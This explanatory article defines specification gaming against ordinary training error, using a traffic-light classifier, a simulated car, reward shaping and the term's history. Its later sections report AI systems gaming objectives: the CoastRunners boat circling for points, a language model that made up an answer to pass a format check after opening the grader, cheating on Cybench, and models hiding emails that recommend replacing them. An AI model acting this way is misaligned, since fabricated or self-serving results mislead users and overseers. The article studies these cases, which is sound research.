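# Specification gaming in machine learning: what the term means and how it differs from ordinary training error

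## How is a classifier trained, and what counts as its error?

Specification gaming is a machine learning term for behaviour that satisfies the objective a programmer wrote down without achieving what the programmer wanted. In machine learning, a program works out the rules for a task from examples or by trial and error, but the programmer still has to write down some measure of success. Ordinary error is a bad score on that measure, and much of machine learning consists of techniques for reducing it. Specification gaming occurs when the program scores well but doesn't do what the programmer wanted.

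Ordinary error has the more settled vocabulary, and it shows up most clearly in a task that is easy to write down. A CAPTCHA is a test on a website that asks visitors to prove they are human, often by picking out the tiles of a picture that contain some object. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, give the choice of tiles with a traffic light as a task that a designer can describe precisely without much trouble. Suppose a designer wants a model that does this. (All figures for the traffic-light model are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

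### Tiles, labels and loss

The computer receives each tile as a grid of numbers giving the colour and brightness of its pixels. This grid is the input. A person has already labelled the tile "yes" if it contains a traffic light and "no" if it does not. The model is a formula that turns the input into an answer, in this case the probability that the tile contains a traffic light. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a modern image model has millions of them. Before training, the parameters have more or less random values, so the model's answers are useless. A model that sorts inputs into categories is called a classifier, and learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning.

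The designer has a training set of 10,000 labelled tiles, and 2,500 of them contain a traffic light. The usual theory assumes that the tiles come from a single source, called the distribution, which produces each kind of tile with a fixed frequency. For example, a quarter of its tiles contain a traffic light, and some other fixed fraction are night scenes. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Recht also make the customary assumption that each draw is independent of the others. They concede that real sampling rarely fits these assumptions, since populations change over time and can be hard even to define.

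Training needs a number to push down. For a single tile that number is the loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct label and large when it does not. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. On a tile that does contain a traffic light, an answer of 0.9 costs 0.11, an answer of 0.6 costs 0.51, and an answer of 0.1 costs 2.30. The average over the whole training set is the objective function:

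average loss = (1/n) × [loss on tile 1 + loss on tile 2 + … + loss on tile n]

The procedure for lowering it is repetitive. The training program picks a tile, computes the loss, and works out for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. The program then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

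new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. After one step, the answer on our tile might go from 0.60 to 0.63 and its loss from 0.51 to 0.46. The same step may worsen the answer on another tile, but over many thousands of steps the average loss usually falls.

The designer cares about the number of wrong answers, but training uses logarithms because that number doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters. A tiny change in the parameters almost never flips an answer from wrong to right, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. Hardt and Recht note that gradient training fails entirely on the raw count, and that minimising it directly is computationally intractable in general, even for very simple models. Designers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and hope that the count falls with it. It mostly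 does, though practitioners often rely on trial and error rather than proof.

### Training error, fresh error and the gap

To count mistakes, the designer treats any probability of at least 0.5 as "yes" and anything lower as "no". After training, the model gets 200 of the 10,000 training tiles wrong. Its training error, the share of training examples where its answer differs from the stated label, is 2%.

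That figure alone is weak evidence that the model can find traffic lights, because a large enough model can memorise its training examples. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet and Watson (2025) demonstrate this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They shuffle the labels, so that a picture of a 4 may be labelled 7, and train a small network on the result. The training loss still falls, but accuracy on digits held back from training stays at 10%, the same as random guessing among ten digits.

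So the designer draws 10,000 fresh tiles from the same distribution, none of them used in training, and counts again. The model gets 350 wrong, an error of 3.5%. The generalisation gap is the error on fresh examples minus the training error, here 1.5 percentage points. (Some authors, among them those of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, write the difference the other way round, so that the same gap comes out negative.) The three numbers fit together by definition:

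error on fresh tiles (3.5%) = training error (2%) + generalisation gap (1.5 points)

Hardt and Recht rightly call this identity a tautology, but it separates the task of fitting the examples in hand from the task of making that fit carry over to examples nobody has used yet.

The 3.5% is an estimate, because nobody can test the model on every tile the source might produce. With 10,000 independent tiles, the true rate very probably lies between about 3.1% and 3.9%. This range assumes that the model was fixed before the test. If the designer trains fifty models and keeps the one that does best on the fresh tiles, its measured error will tend to be a little too low, because it did best partly by luck. Chollet and Watson recommend three sets for this reason: one for training, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set that stays untouched until the end. Hardt (2025) writes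 in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning depends on "one simple trick", the split between training data and test data.

Whether a 3.5% error is good depends on what a trivial rule would score. A model that answers "no" to every tile is wrong on the tiles with a traffic light, which are 2,500 of 10,000, or 25%. It is also wrong on about 25% of fresh tiles from the same source, so its generalisation gap is close to zero even though the model is useless. The trained model's 3.5% is good because it is far below 25%. If only one tile in a hundred had contained a traffic light, the same useless rule would have scored 1%.

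An error rate also combines two kinds of mistake, misses and false alarms. All 2,500 of the constant model's mistakes are missed traffic lights. A designer who minds misses more than false alarms can give misses more weight in the loss, and training will then produce a different balance between the two. If the designer chooses the weights poorly, the outcome can be bad even when the error is low.

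### Where the errors come from

The two parts of the error need different remedies. Ng's handbook *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022) gives the example of a cat recogniser with a target error of 5%. If the error is 15% on the training set and 16% on new pictures, adding more training pictures will hardly help, because the model does not yet do well enough on the ones it has. If the figures are 1% and 11%, the model fits its training pictures well, and almost all of the error on new pictures comes from the gap between the two figures.

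Too little training data mainly widens the gap between a classifier's error on its training examples and its error on new ones, and adding data narrows it. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how accuracy changed with the amount of training data for a text classifier that, for instance, chooses which department should handle a customer's message. It got 74.3% of new items right with 143 training examples and 86.9% with 2,818. Most of the gain came early, and the last quarter of the data added nothing measurable. A language model wrote all the examples and labels, so the exact figures may not carry over to human data, but one would expect accuracy to rise and then flatten as data is added.

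A model that is too simple has a high error even on its training data, and the usual advice is to use a bigger one. Chollet and Watson train a one-layer model on the handwritten digits, and its loss on held-back digits stops falling however long they train it. With two more layers, the model fits quickly and begins to overfit after eight passes through the data, meaning that it learns quirks of the training set that do not hold elsewhere. More data or stopping training earlier can then reduce the overfitting.

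A classifier can also make errors because its training used a poor learning rate or stopped too early. In another demonstration, the learning rate is set far too high, at 1, and accuracy stays between 20% and 40% because each step overshoots. The same model trains normally at a rate of 0.01, so neither the data nor the model's size was at fault. The remedy is to adjust the learning rate or let an unfinished run continue.

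Wrong labels are more troublesome because they damage both the training and the measurement. If an annotator marks a tile "no" when it has a traffic light in the corner, a model that correctly answers "yes" is counted as wrong. Such errors are common even in data that researchers use to rank models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates that an average of 3.3% of labels are wrong across the test sets of ten widely used datasets, and 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

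To measure how much wrong labels harm training, Khan and Misri deliberately corrupted some training labels and kept the test labels clean. Randomly replacing 10% of the labels made no detectable difference to accuracy, while replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points and 40% by 8.7. When they instead replaced 20% of the labels with the option the model already tended to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as with random errors. These results come from single runs, so the decimals may not be reliable. The pattern still makes sense, because random errors partly cancel, while errors in the same direction teach the model a consistent mistake. The remedy is to proofread labels, starting with the categories that people mix up.

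Some error remains whatever the designer does. For example, careful people will disagree about a tile that shows three pixels of a traffic light's casing. Ng calls the lowest achievable error rate the optimal error rate and subtracts it before judging a model. If it were 1% for the CAPTCHA tiles, the model's 3.5% error would consist of 1 point that no model could remove, 1 point of avoidable training error, and the 1.5-point gap. A clearer rule for annotators, such as one on whether the pole counts, might reduce the first part, but a larger model would not.

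All of this assumes that the tiles in use come from the same distribution as the training tiles. If the training tiles show upright traffic lights by day, and the designer then uses the model on night scenes from a country where the lights hang sideways from wires, the 3.5% figure is not guaranteed to hold. *Dive into Deep Learning* states that once the distribution may shift, nothing can be concluded about generalisation without some further assumption about how the old and new sources are related. The practical fix is to collect and label tiles from the new source, measure the error on them, and retrain with them included.

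### Rewards and sequences of actions

Many tasks, such as driving across a town, do not consist of separate questions that each have a right answer. There may be no single correct moment to brake, and whether a turn was wise may only become clear some streets later. For such tasks, designers use another kind of objective called a reward, which is a number that scores what happens as a system acts. Rudner and Toner treat "loss function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent terms, except that training lowers a loss and raises a reward.

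The system that acts is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a cycle in which the agent chooses an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent updates its internal state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the whole sequence of steps.

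In another example with invented numbers, a simulated car earns 100 points for reaching its destination, loses 1 point for every second of the trip, and loses 50 for running a red light. A trip that stops at every red light and takes 60 seconds scores 40. A trip that runs one red light and saves 20 seconds scores 100 − 40 − 50 = 10. Nobody labels each press of the brake as right or wrong. The training program has the car try many trips and makes the actions that tended to go with higher totals more likely.

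A reward gives less information than a label. If the label on a tile is "yes", the training program can compute the error of any possible answer. A reward gives information only about the action the agent took, not about what another action would have earned. *Sequoia* (2021), a paper on software for research into continual learning, draws this contrast and adds another that matters more for gaming: in supervised learning it is usually assumed that the learner's output doesn't affect what it receives next, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent's action generally does.

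The traffic-light classifier's answer to one tile does not affect which tile comes next. This normally holds during training, though it can fail after release, as when spammers rewrite their messages to get around a filter. The classifier's error rate is therefore measured on a fixed set of questions, and two classifiers can be tested on the same 10,000 tiles. The simulated car has no such fixed set. If it turns left at the first junction, it meets the streets on the left and none of those on the right. Each change to the policy changes the mix of situations the agent learns from. If it settles early on always turning left, another ten thousand trips will teach it nothing about the road on the right.

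## What does "specification gaming" mean, and who decides what was intended?

Suppose the simulated car, with the same rewards as before, has to pass a junction with a petrol station on the corner. A car that cuts across the forecourt whenever the light is red never crosses a stop line. It arrives after 40 seconds and scores 60 (also invented figures), whereas a car that waits at the lights scores 40. Training will favour cutting across the forecourt, although the programmer wanted the car to obey traffic lights.

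In *Specification gaming*, a post on the website of the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and much later work repeats this definition. Rudner and Toner say that the algorithm reaches its objective by techniques "totally disconnected from what the operator wanted". This stronger wording does not fit the car, which does take its passenger to the right address. To label the behaviour of language models, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as specification gaming if it is unintended by the model's developers or users and scores highly by some evaluation function.

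### The parts of the definition

Specification gaming requires a specification, which may include more than the reward. Krakovna and colleagues also count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards, which are given for progress along the way. One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its programmer had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics, and under this broader definition that assumption is part of the specification.

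In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment because the two usually need different fixes, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. In the car's case, the programmer could subtract points for leaving the road or put a wall round the petrol station.

The behaviour must also satisfy the specification. A car that runs a red light and scores 10 has not gamed the specification, because it does badly by the programmer's own measure. But rewards come in degrees, and few have a threshold at which the objective counts as satisfied. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues write "scores highly" and decide what that means in each of their tests. A natural threshold is the score of the intended behaviour, which is 40 in the forecourt example, where the car scores 60. Even this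 is slightly too strict, since a learner may settle on a trick that scores a little less than the proper solution but is far easier to find.

Finally, the behaviour has to miss the intended outcome, whether by a little or a lot. Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student copying a classmate's homework. The student's answers are right, but the teacher wanted right answers mainly as a sign that the student had learned the material.

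### How the term arose

Programmers saw this behaviour long before it had this name. Dharna and colleagues retell a 1994 experiment in which Karl Sims bred virtual creatures, keeping those whose centre of mass moved fastest horizontally. Sims hoped for creatures that walked, but the process produced tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed "reward hacking" among five research problems. An objective function is open to reward hacking if an easy trick earns the maximum score while defeating the designer's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. The paper presented reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, an older term for an agent taking control of the mechanism that computes its reward. It also described objective functions as things that can be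 "gamed", with the word still in quotation marks.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presented a set of small test environments for learning agents, used the phrase "reward gaming". Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on those environments, published *Specification gaming examples in AI* on 2 April 2018, combining cases from several smaller lists into a master list. The broader name suited the list because an evolutionary algorithm like the one Sims used has a fitness function instead of a reward, and it can satisfy that function in the wrong way just as a reinforcement learner can. Krakovna called the category "somewhat vague" and limited it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". By April 2020 the list had about 60 entries.

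The 2018 list described behaviour that fails "according to the human designer's intent". The 2020 definition in the DeepMind post mentions only "the intended outcome", which leaves open whose intention counts, although the rest of the post still refers to the designer.

Researchers now apply the term to language models that have finished training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call this deployment-time specification gaming. Rewards no longer adjust such a model's parameters, so its specification consists of its instructions and whatever check someone will run on the result. In one of their tests, a model working through a set of tasks found that the file describing one of them was empty and made up an answer that passed a format check. They note that some people use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training, while others use it for any exploit of an evaluation. *Every Model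 Cheats* (2026) also treats cheating on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, as an instance of specification gaming.

### The ideal, design and revealed specifications

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, which here is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is the proxy the designer builds in, which might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does once it is in use.

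That formula has no term for the condition of the mug. A robot that cracks the mug by slamming it down on the right spot, quickly and well clear of everything else, still gets full marks. Its behaviour fits the design specification, but that specification departs from the ideal one. A clumsy robot that drops the mug halfway across the room also breaks it, but loses points because its behaviour departs from the design specification. This is ordinary failure, which more practice may correct, whereas correcting the slamming requires a better formula.

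An engineer can inspect the reward formula and the robot's behaviour, but nobody has a copy of the ideal specification. In experiments, researchers therefore write one themselves. Leike and colleagues gave each of their environments a reward and a separate performance function that is hidden from the agent. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) also builds a known gap between the reward and the true objective into the environment, so that the size of the gap can be measured exactly. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover the gap afterwards and then argue about what they had wanted.

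### Neighbouring terms

The mug robot can also serve to place the terms that surround specification gaming. The cases in the right-hand column are invented.

| Term | What it refers to | With the mug robot |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | A mismatch between the specification and the intended outcome | The formula leaves out the condition of the mug |
| Specification gaming | Behaviour that scores well because of such a mismatch | The robot slams the mug down and gets full marks |
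| Reward tampering | Interference with the mechanism or data that produce the reward | The robot turns the camera so that the mug seems to be in the right place |
| Negative side effect | Damage to something that the specification ignores | The robot scratches the table on its way |
| Goodhart's law | The tendency of a measure to fail once people steer by it | Distance from other objects no longer indicates careful handling |

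A reward formula can be misspecified without being gamed. A robot that never tries slamming the mug will not learn that slamming earns a high reward, so its formula will look fine.

Researchers mostly agree about examples like these, but they disagree about which term includes which. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as two names for the same thing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses "reward hacking" as a heading over two kinds of study, one about specification gaming and one about models that rewrote their own reward functions. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) introduce specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, but then list it as one of six categories of reward hacking, next to reward tampering, wireheading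 and "proxy optimization". Their example of proxy optimization, a system that pursues clicks at the expense of user satisfaction, also fits DeepMind's definition of specification gaming.

Krakovna's own work has classified tampering in two different ways. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, an August 2019 post by Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, put tampering in a class of its own. Eight months later, the DeepMind post that both of them signed listed avoiding reward tampering as one of three challenges in solving specification gaming.

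The division in the 2019 post has a mathematical basis. Let U* be what the designer wants and U the proxy that the system maximises.

- In specification gaming, the intended behaviour is only a local maximum of U. Small departures from it lower the score, but some quite different behaviour scores higher. For the car, running a light cuts the score from 40 to 10, while the forecourt raises it to 60.
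- In a side effect, the intended behaviour still has the highest score but shares it with others, because U is indifferent to something, such as whether a vase breaks.
- In tampering, the agent raises U by a route that has nothing to do with U*, for example by editing the reward function.

A side effect can also be specification gaming. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. If the robot is rewarded for speed, the careful route scores lower than the one that breaks the vase, so breaking it counts as gaming by the 2019 criterion.

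Researchers also disagree about how Goodhart's law relates to specification gaming. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the law's original form, in which a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it to control something. The paper adds that later writers have stretched the law so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous. Amodei and colleagues count it as one of six sources of reward hacking. In their example, clean rooms in an office normally go with a high use of bleach, so the designer rewards a robot for using bleach, and the robot pours the bleach down the drain. Krakovna and Kumar instead treat incentive problems in general as instances of the law, with specification gaming as one of several kinds.

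The choice of label hardly matters for a single case, but it matters when comparing rates. A rate of "reward hacking" that includes tampering is not directly comparable to a rate of "specification gaming" that excludes it, so readers need to check which behaviours the researchers scored.

### Unforeseen or unwanted

However they arrange the terms, all these writers rely on an intended outcome, and that is the weakest part of the definition.

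Krakovna and colleagues grant that the same behaviour can be good or bad, depending on what people want from the algorithm. People who develop learning algorithms want to know whether an algorithm can reach a given objective, and they often test this on old Atari video games. An agent that finds a loophole and gets a huge score has passed that test and shown some ingenuity. For people who want the task itself done, the loophole is a failure. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a famous move in the board game Go with a robot arm that flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it, because its reward measured only the height of the block's bottom face.

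The Go move came in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a way of pressing on an opponent's stone. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team in Seoul, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues in London, remembers that their commentator paused and that for an hour or two it was unclear where the game was going. AlphaGo won, and human players have since studied its moves and improved.

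Move 37 was at least as unexpected as the flipped block. "Unintended" can mean that nobody foresaw a behaviour or that nobody wanted it, and only the second meaning distinguishes the two cases. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win by any legal moves, and Move 37 helped it do so. The Lego designers wanted a stack but got an upside-down block. The two-part rule of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues would cover Move 37 if "unintended" meant "unforeseen", since the move scored highly. The word "undesired", which they use elsewhere, is better.

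Asking what the designer wanted doesn't always give a clear answer either. Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum, from the flipped block at one end to Move 37 at the other, and say they have no objective way to tell them apart. A case from physics shows how similar the two kinds of solution can be. In 2014 Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for laboratory set-ups producing complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between photons (particles of light). Krenn allowed it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible joint states, and assumed the upper limit was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found a set-up with 10. It had arranged the light paths so that either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, with both possibilities present at once, which made the source itself an extra variable.

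This closely resembles the robot that slid along the floor, since in both cases the program got past a limit that existed only in its programmer's assumptions. But Krenn's result held in real physics. It was related to a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known, and it led to further discoveries. If a bug in the simulator had produced the tenth dimension, the same output would have been a nuisance. Krenn needed a few days of discussion with a supervisor to work out what the program had found.

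Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) allow for this delay in *MONA* by defining reward hacking as earning high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood". Move 37 is not reward hacking under this definition, because the experts who doubted it at first admired it once they understood it. But applying the definition requires someone who can understand the strategy. They point out that Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling move that leads to a win must be good. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy could be a discovery or a bad plan that the reward overrates, and they do not expect people always to be able to tell which.

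Designers may also have had no definite intention. Farquhar and colleagues mention the video game StarCraft, where people may assume, without saying so, that a player can make only so many actions per minute. If a program wins by clicking faster than any human could, one designer may call it cheating and another a fair win, and both may be considering the question for the first time. In such cases the designer decides after seeing the behaviour, and "intended" describes that decision more than any earlier intention.

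### When developer and user disagree

The discussion so far has assumed a single designer with a single intention, and Amodei, Krakovna and Farquhar and their colleagues all refer to the designer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead takes the user's intentions as the target, and suggests that some of them have no simple formal statement and must be learned. The designer and the user are usually the same person for a robot arm in a laboratory, but not for a commercial product.

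In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a language model sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore. One message, from a coworker, recommends switching to a better email assistant. If the model marks it "ignore", the user misses useful advice, and the researchers count this as gaming. But the company that sells the current assistant might be happy with the result. Their rule covers actions "unintended by a model's developers or users", which can be read in two ways. If it means that neither party intended the action, suppressing the email isn't gaming when the company welcomes it. If one party's objection is enough, suppressing the email is gaming, but so is a shop's chatbot following the shop's orders to keep quiet about a cheaper rival.

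Rudner and Toner face the same problem with social media. Platforms train their recommendation systems to keep users engaged, and for some users the most engaging material appears to be disinformation or extremist content. Rudner and Toner call this a specification problem because the platforms would "presumably" like engagement without radicalised users, but that is a guess about what the companies want. If a company wants engagement and doesn't mind how it comes about, its system does what the company intended, and from the company's point of view the specification is correct. The harm to users is the same either way, and Rudner and Toner say later that a well-specified system can do damage when its designer is malicious or indifferent.

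Always deferring to users would not settle what was intended, because a system can change what they want. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system rewarded for satisfying drivers. It could give good directions, or it could nudge drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. Drivers would be satisfied either way, so telling the two apart requires knowing what they wanted before the system influenced them, not just asking them afterwards.

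Dharna and colleagues conclude that choosing whose preferences should govern a system is not a purely technical matter, and that people should make the choice democratically. That may be right for society at large, but it doesn't help a researcher decide how to label a transcript. For that, it seems enough to name the person or group whose intentions are the standard, because a behaviour games a specification only relative to someone's intentions and may suit others very well.

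### Does "gaming" imply a motive?

In ordinary English, someone who games a system knows what the rules are for and gets round them on purpose. "Hacking" and "cheating" also suggest bad faith. But Sims's falling towers evolved without any such intent, because evolution kept whatever moved fastest and no part of the process contained the idea of walking. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about an agent that exploits a programming error in its reward. From the agent's perspective, the error is "simply how the environment works", and exploiting it is as valid a way to get reward as any other. All three words can also shift blame onto the agent, whereas Krakovna and colleagues trace these behaviours to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

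Still, the word "gaming" has advantages. People already use it for a high score that doesn't serve its purpose, and neither "error" nor "failure" conveys that the score is high. "Misspecification" avoids suggesting a motive, but it refers to the flaw in the objective rather than the resulting behaviour. The everyday use of "gaming" may not imply much of a motive either. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that received fish for bringing litter to its handler. It hid the litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces to trade one at a time. One can call that gaming the reward without deciding what the dolphin thought about the handler's wish for a clean pool.

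Language models have made the stronger sense harder to dismiss. *Every Model Cheats* cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that models showed awareness that their behaviour went against what users intended. In the empty-file case, the model opened the program that would grade its work before it made up an answer. This is better evidence of something like a motive than the older examples provide, though the text a model writes while working on a task may not fully describe what led to its answer.

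Good behaviour is no easier to interpret, since an agent that leaves a loophole alone may not have noticed it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used the 2017 environments again, this time with language models as the agents, and found that some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues look for the influence of a score using only the model's behavior. In the email test, they also ran a version in which the colleague recommends replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program, which wouldn't affect the model. The gaming rate is the share of messages the model hides when its own replacement is at stake, minus the share it hides in the Slack version. If it hid 30% of the threatening messages and 10% of the harmless ones (invented figures), the gaming rate would be 20%. A model that is merely bad at sorting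 email should hide both kinds about equally often, giving a rate near zero. A positive rate indicates that the threat of replacement affects what the model does, but it doesn't establish that the model understands the user's wishes and disregards them.

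## How does a learner come to satisfy its objective by the wrong means?

Trial and error is enough to produce specification gaming. Suppose, using invented figures, that the simulated car at first waits at red lights on 99 trips out of 100, and that random variation in training makes it cut across the forecourt on the other. Waiting scores 40 and cutting across scores 60, so the average score is 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 60 = 40.2. A common training method compares each trip's score with the average. Cutting across scored 19.8 points above average, so the training program makes the actions on that trip more likely. Waiting scored 0.2 points below, so waiting becomes slightly less likely. Once the car cuts across on 5 trips out of 100, the average is 41, and cutting across still scores 19 points more than that. This continues until the car hardly ever waits.

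The training program uses only the actions and their scores, so the programmer's wish for a law-abiding car can affect the result only through those scores.

Evolutionary algorithms also select by score. They score a population of candidates, copy the best ones with small random changes, and then score the copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who use these algorithms. It reports that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving what the researcher wanted.

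A learner can adopt an unintended behaviour that scores no higher than the intended one, because simpler behaviours are easier to find by chance. Suppose each step of a behaviour has a 1 in 10 chance of happening by accident. A two-step trick then turns up about once in 100 trials, and a ten-step solution about once in 10 billion. In a million trials, the learner will find the trick about 10,000 times and almost certainly never find the solution. If both earn the maximum score, training reinforces the trick, and the learner could not raise its score by finding the solution.

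Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. That rule scored as well as real learning and needed far fewer connections. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

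### Bonuses for partial progress

A reward given only for complete success may be too hard to find by chance. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When the reward was 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm learned nothing, because random movements practically never stack two bricks. With a bonus of 0.25 for lifting the brick, the arm slowly learned to grasp. With another bonus for reaching the brick, it learned to grasp much faster, but it learned to stack only when the reward also rose smoothly as the arm got closer to each goal.

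Reward shaping, which adds bonuses for intermediate steps, can backfire. In one early attempt to train a robot arm to stack bricks, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), from the AI company OpenAI, describes the best-known example, a boat in the video game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

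Krakovna and colleagues classify the points for targets as a shaping reward, although nobody at OpenAI had added them. They were part of the game's own score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing. The points still work like a bonus for progress, because a boat that follows the course passes the targets on its way.

With invented numbers, if each target is worth 10 points and a lap of the lagoon hits three, a boat with time for 20 laps earns 600 points, while a boat that finishes the race earns 100 in total. The training method isn't at fault here, because circling is the best policy under this reward.

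Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer first gives every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number called its potential, written Φ. The potential can be any estimate of how promising the state is, such as how far along the course the boat has got. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

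bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 1 there is no shrinking, and the bonus is just the change in potential. Suppose the boat circles through three points, A, B and C, with potentials of 10, 20 and 30:

- from A to B, the bonus is 20 − 10 = +10
- from B to C, the bonus is 30 − 20 = +10
- from C back to A, the bonus is 10 − 30 = −20

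The lap earns 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. Any other loop also earns zero, because the boat gains each potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Twenty laps therefore earn nothing, and finishing for 100 is the better policy.

The argument also works when γ is below 1. The bonus for the second step then counts γ times as much as the first, the bonus for the third counts γ² times as much, and so on. Over a trip of T steps, starting in state s₀ and ending in state s_T, the potentials in between cancel:

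total of the discounted bonuses = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's total equally and does not change how the policies rank.

The requirement that the potential be zero in the final state is easy to overlook. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it also applies when a time limit cuts a training run short. If the boat starts at a potential of zero and time runs out where the potential is 120, it keeps a 120-point bonus and outscores a boat that earned 100 points for finishing. Setting the potential to zero at the end removes that bonus.

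Ng and colleagues also proved that any change not based on a potential, other than rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy earn the most reward. Such a change may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer needs to know more about the environment to be sure. The researchers traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses of this kind.

A bonus that cannot change the best policy can still help the learner find that policy sooner. Many learning programs keep a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for such programs a potential-based bonus has the same effect as adding the potentials to the initial estimates. The bonus influences which actions the learner tries first, so a poorly chosen one can slow learning.

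The theorem guarantees only that a potential-based bonus won't change which policy is best under the original reward. If the original reward is CoastRunners' own score, circling is already the best policy and remains so with any such bonus. Müller and Kudenko note that the incentive to reach a goal has to come from the original reward, because this kind of shaping cannot create one. The researchers would have had to replace the game's score with a reward for finishing before they could use a potential-based bonus to speed up training toward that goal.

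### Incomplete descriptions of success

The flipped Lego block comes from the same stacking experiments. Popov and colleagues wanted the arm to grasp the brick. Their reward counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, because they reasoned that it could get that high only if the arm was holding it. In one attempt, the arm instead flipped the brick over because of "a grasping reward calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down without picking it up.

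The bonus for partial progress was faulty because its description of a lifted brick was incomplete. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a stacked brick would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Such conditions are easy to leave out because people take them for granted.

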